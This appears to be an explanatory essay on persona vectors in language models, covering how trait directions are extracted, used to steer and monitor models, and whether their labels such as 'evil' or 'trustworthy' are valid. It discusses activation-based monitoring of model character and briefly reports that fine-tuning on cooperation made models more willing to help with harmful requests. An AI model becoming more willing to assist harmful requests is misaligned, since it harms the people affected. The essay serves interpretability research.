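Suppose the layer had only two units, and the averages were (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The vector would be their difference, (2, −1). To monitor the model, we project the activity for a new answer onto this vector. The average evil answer has a projection of 2.24 and the average harmless one has a projection of 0. An answer at (2, 1) has a projection of 1.34, which is 60 per cent of the way from the harmless average to the evil one. To steer the model, we add a multiple of the vector to the activity while the model writes. Adding half the vector would move a typical harmless answer from (1, 2) to (2, 1.5).

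This subtraction captures anything that differs between the two sets, as did the averages that Albohn and colleagues took of sorted faces. If the evil answers were also shorter or ruder, the vector would partly represent shortness or rudeness.

Anthropic used persona vectors to steer models, to monitor how fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) changes their character, and to filter training data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have since measured how well steering works, using an evil vector from a model not yet trained as an assistant. Adding the vector raised the average score for evil by 11 points out of 100 when the model continued descriptions of a character, by 22 in dialogues and by 7 in stories. The scores varied widely from answer to answer, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

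Subtracting a trait's vector should reduce the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering models away from unwanted traits as they wrote reduced the traits to below 6 per cent of answers, usually with little loss of coherence. The exception was hallucination (making things up) in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40 per cent at the strongest setting. This was a fairly easy test, since the traits appeared in only 4 to 34 per cent of answers before steering. Fine-tuning the same models on examples of the traits raised that share to between 89 and 100 per cent.

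### Traits the model already shows

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits from two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models already scored at least 70 out of 100 on trustworthiness towards a person seeking psychological help, and adding the vector for that trait raised the score by no more than 10 points. Adding vectors raised scores most for styles the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole.

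There was little room for improvement, so this doesn't show that the trustworthiness vector is mislabelled. Subtracting the vector would be a better test. If the replies became less trustworthy but stayed just as polite and fluent, the label would look right. Zeng and colleagues say they did not systematically steer in the negative direction or compare their vectors with random ones of the same length.

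They also added the vectors for two traits at once in Qwen3-8B, testing 171 pairs. If traits added up, as the strong form of the linear hypothesis suggests, the model should have shown both. It did so for 64 pairs. For 67 pairs, one trait prevailed over the other, and for the remaining 40, both fell more than 20 points below the levels they reached alone. However, the researchers used both vectors at maximum strength, which may have pushed the activity outside its normal range. The failures are stronger evidence against adding large vectors than against the idea that ordinary activity is a sum.

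### Steering a trait without finding where it is

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that steering can verify an interpretation. If adding an "honesty" direction makes a model more honest, they say, we can be more confident that we have found the right representation. But quite different directions can pass this test.

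Suppose later layers respond only to the first of two units. Steering with (1, 0) or (1, 3) then has the same effect on the output, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.32. The second unit is like a null direction of one of Chang and Tsao's face cells. Steering shows that some part of a vector affects the later layers, but not how large that part is.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They extracted persona vectors at 17 points during the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, and could do so after 0.22 per cent of it. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of that training, an angle of more than 70 degrees, but they could still steer the finished model towards the same traits. The early and late vectors for a trait such as "evil" probably share a part that matters, and each also contains a good deal that doesn't.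 The alternative is that both directions have an equal claim to the name "evil", in which case the name does not identify a single direction.

Zeng and colleagues likewise caution that a vector can steer a model successfully without being the unique or complete representation of a trait, and cite a mathematical proof that steering experiments can't identify a unique vector. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research on the Big Five personality traits in which directions worked well as probes but less well for steering, so the best direction for reading a trait from a model's activity may not be the best one for changing it.

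### Which reviews seem trustworthy?

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) examines the trustworthiness of people who write texts, rather than that of the model. The study used 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. The researchers gave these accounts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they fitted a linear probe to distinguish accounts rated more trustworthy from those rated less trustworthy.

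The probe on the best head was correct 66.5 per cent of the time in Llama, 61.8 per cent in Qwen and 66.9 per cent in Mistral. If the two groups were the same size and the probe made both kinds of mistake equally often, 66.9 per cent accuracy would correspond to only about 0.08 bits of information out of a possible 1.

Picking the best head also inflates these figures. The researchers tested the probes on 280 accounts, a fifth of the total, and each model has roughly 800 to 1,000 heads. If every probe guessed at random between two equally common answers, the best of that many independent probes would still score about 60 per cent. Llama and Mistral score clearly higher than that, but Qwen scores only slightly higher.

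The prompt makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers told the model that it was an evaluator of perceived trustworthiness, asked it to answer "high" or "low", and recorded its activity just before the answer. The probes may therefore have detected the answer the model was about to give. Brain recordings made while people rate faces have the same problem. A better test would be to record the activity while the model summarised the review or guessed the product's price.

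Yeo and colleagues also fitted probes for other properties and found that fairness, certainty and joy were among the easiest to decode. They take this as a sign that the models' representation of trust resembles people's. But they compared properties using the F1 score, which depends on how common a property is. If a property is present in 80 per cent of the accounts, a probe that labels every account positive gets an F1 of 0.89. The "trustworthiness" probe might also be responding to cheerfulness, and the study didn't test whether the models use the probe's direction.

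### Twenty-four directions with no opposites

If trait directions mean what their names suggest, vectors for opposed traits should point in roughly opposite directions. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strongly negative cosines between persona vectors for opposing traits, as this predicts. The method may guarantee some of this opposition. If the instructions that suppress one trait resemble those that ask for its opposite, subtracting the averages will produce nearly opposite vectors.

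In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait. They gave every copy 50 neutral prompts and took the difference between its average activity and the original model's as the direction for that trait. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

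Much of the overlap came from a drift that all the copies shared, which made up about 52 per cent of each direction's length. If the directions were otherwise unrelated, this drift alone would produce cosines of about 0.52², or 0.27. If two directions were otherwise exactly opposed, their cosine would be 0.27 − 0.73, or −0.46, so a drift of this size couldn't have hidden perfect opposites. When the researchers removed the drift, traits they expected to be opposed were no more opposed than pairs chosen at random.

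They also compared the directions with the models' behaviour. A factor analysis of behaviour had found six groups of traits. Only one group, empathy, reappeared in the models' activity more clearly than expected by chance.

This is a serious problem for inferring the structure of a model's character from the angles between its directions, but the test had limits. The "opposed" traits, which included caring about humans and acquiring resources, were not true antonyms, since a model could become more inclined to both. Neutral prompts may also have given the models little occasion to show the traits. A fairer test would fine-tune one copy of a model to be kind and another to be cruel, then measure both on questions where kindness matters.

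Hunter and colleagues' main experiments, which used newer models and data, raise another difficulty. If training a trait affected other traits in proportion to the cosine between their directions, the effects would be symmetrical, because the cosine is the same in either order. But after fine-tuning on examples, the effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with predictions based on the effect of training B on A. The average effect of training other traits predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.58. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for showing a trait, the predictions based on symmetry had a correlation of 0.56.

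Trait names were also unreliable guides to behaviour. Training models on examples of cooperation made them less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. The new behavioural data also yielded three factors instead of six, and these were similar in all three models tested. The original six factors, which did not match the models' activity, may therefore have described behaviour poorly.

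### Curves, circles and several dimensions

Some concepts may have no single direction. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. If we project them onto the direction through Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. No single direction puts all seven days in order, and adding more of the Monday direction to Tuesday moves it off the circle instead of around it. We need two dimensions to represent the days and a rotation to move from one day to the next.

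Barez and colleagues cite research that found non-linear interactions between features, calculations that depend on non-linear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces. These cases refute the strong form of the linear hypothesis but are compatible with the weak one. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness, which are closer to character traits, each occupy several dimensions. If so, a single "truthful" direction captures only part of how the model represents truthfulness, and two teams could find different directions and both be right.

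The relationship between a trait and a model's activity could also be curved. Readers might trust reviewers who sound fairly confident, but distrust both hesitant and boastful ones. If activity varied in a straight line from hesitant to boastful, a non-linear probe could recover trustworthiness from it, but a linear probe could not. Yeo and colleagues tried non-linear probes on their reviews, and the best were right 64.8 per cent of the time in Llama, 65.5 per cent in Qwen and 67.6 per cent in Mistral. These probes did little or no better than the linear ones, so the study found little sign of such a curve, although 1,120 training examples might be too few to reveal a complicated one.

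### Are single neurons the natural axes?

Researchers can choose from endless directions, and Barez and colleagues explain that whether the network's design makes any of them special depends on the part of the network. Between its attention layers, a language model has blocks of neurons that each apply a non-linear function to their own input. A simple one, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. It changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, the neurons' own axes are special, and researchers call them a privileged basis.

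The residual stream has no such step, so nothing comparable singles out its axes. Persona vectors are directions in the residual stream, so there was no reason to expect them to line up with individual units.

For several years, most researchers thought that single neurons were hard to interpret, even where their axes are privileged, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about nine in ten neurons in an open language model have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis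 for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

These findings make it more reasonable to name some directions than others. The network treats a direction along one neuron's axis separately, while a direction fitted to ratings may be a mixture that is useful only to the researcher. But a neuron can have a single function that doesn't correspond to a trait. "Trustworthy" might combine many neurons, for example those for hedging, politeness and citing sources, much as "dominant" might combine several features of a face.

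A label such as kind–cruel fits an axis only if the two ends are opposites, which is another reason to count positive and negative activity separately. A neuron might respond to apologies when its activity is positive and to place names when it is negative, and no label of this form would fit it.

Researchers could check whether a persona vector is well named by adding it to the residual stream, seeing which neurons respond most, and looking up what those neurons do in ordinary text. If the "evil" vector mainly activated neurons for insults, "rude" would be a better name.

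### Use, error and specificity

Persona vectors do best on the test for use, although most experiments add a trait that was absent, while Harding's test removes information that was already there. Subtracting a vector comes closer to that test. Neither adding nor subtracting a vector shows that the model's choices change along with its words, since a model could talk like a generous person and still keep all the money in a sharing game. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) examines this by steering a model as it plays simple games, then comparing a judge's rating of its answer, the projection of its activity on the vector, and its actual choice, such as how much money it shares.

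It is harder to say when a persona vector would be wrong. If we push a model's activity towards "evil" and it then gives evil advice, the activity helped to make the advice evil, so it has not misdescribed anything. In this respect the vector works like an instruction, such as "add glasses" in an image generator, and can fail only by having no effect. A monitor based on the vector can be wrong, for instance by flagging a harmless answer, but the mistake is then in how we interpret the model.

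A model's activity along a direction for someone else's trustworthiness could misrepresent that person. Suppose the activity places an obviously fake review among the trustworthy ones, and the model recommends the product. If moving the activity towards "untrustworthy" made the model warn the reader instead, the original activity would have misrepresented the reviewer. That result would meet Harding's criterion. Researchers could run this test on the reviews that Yeo and colleagues used.

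Specificity is the weakest point for both kinds of direction. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse requests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel during training and suggest that the two may be intertwined. To separate them, researchers could collect answers from people who are charming but dishonest and from people who are rude but honest. If the rude but honest answers scored higher on the "evil" vector, the vector would be measuring rudeness.
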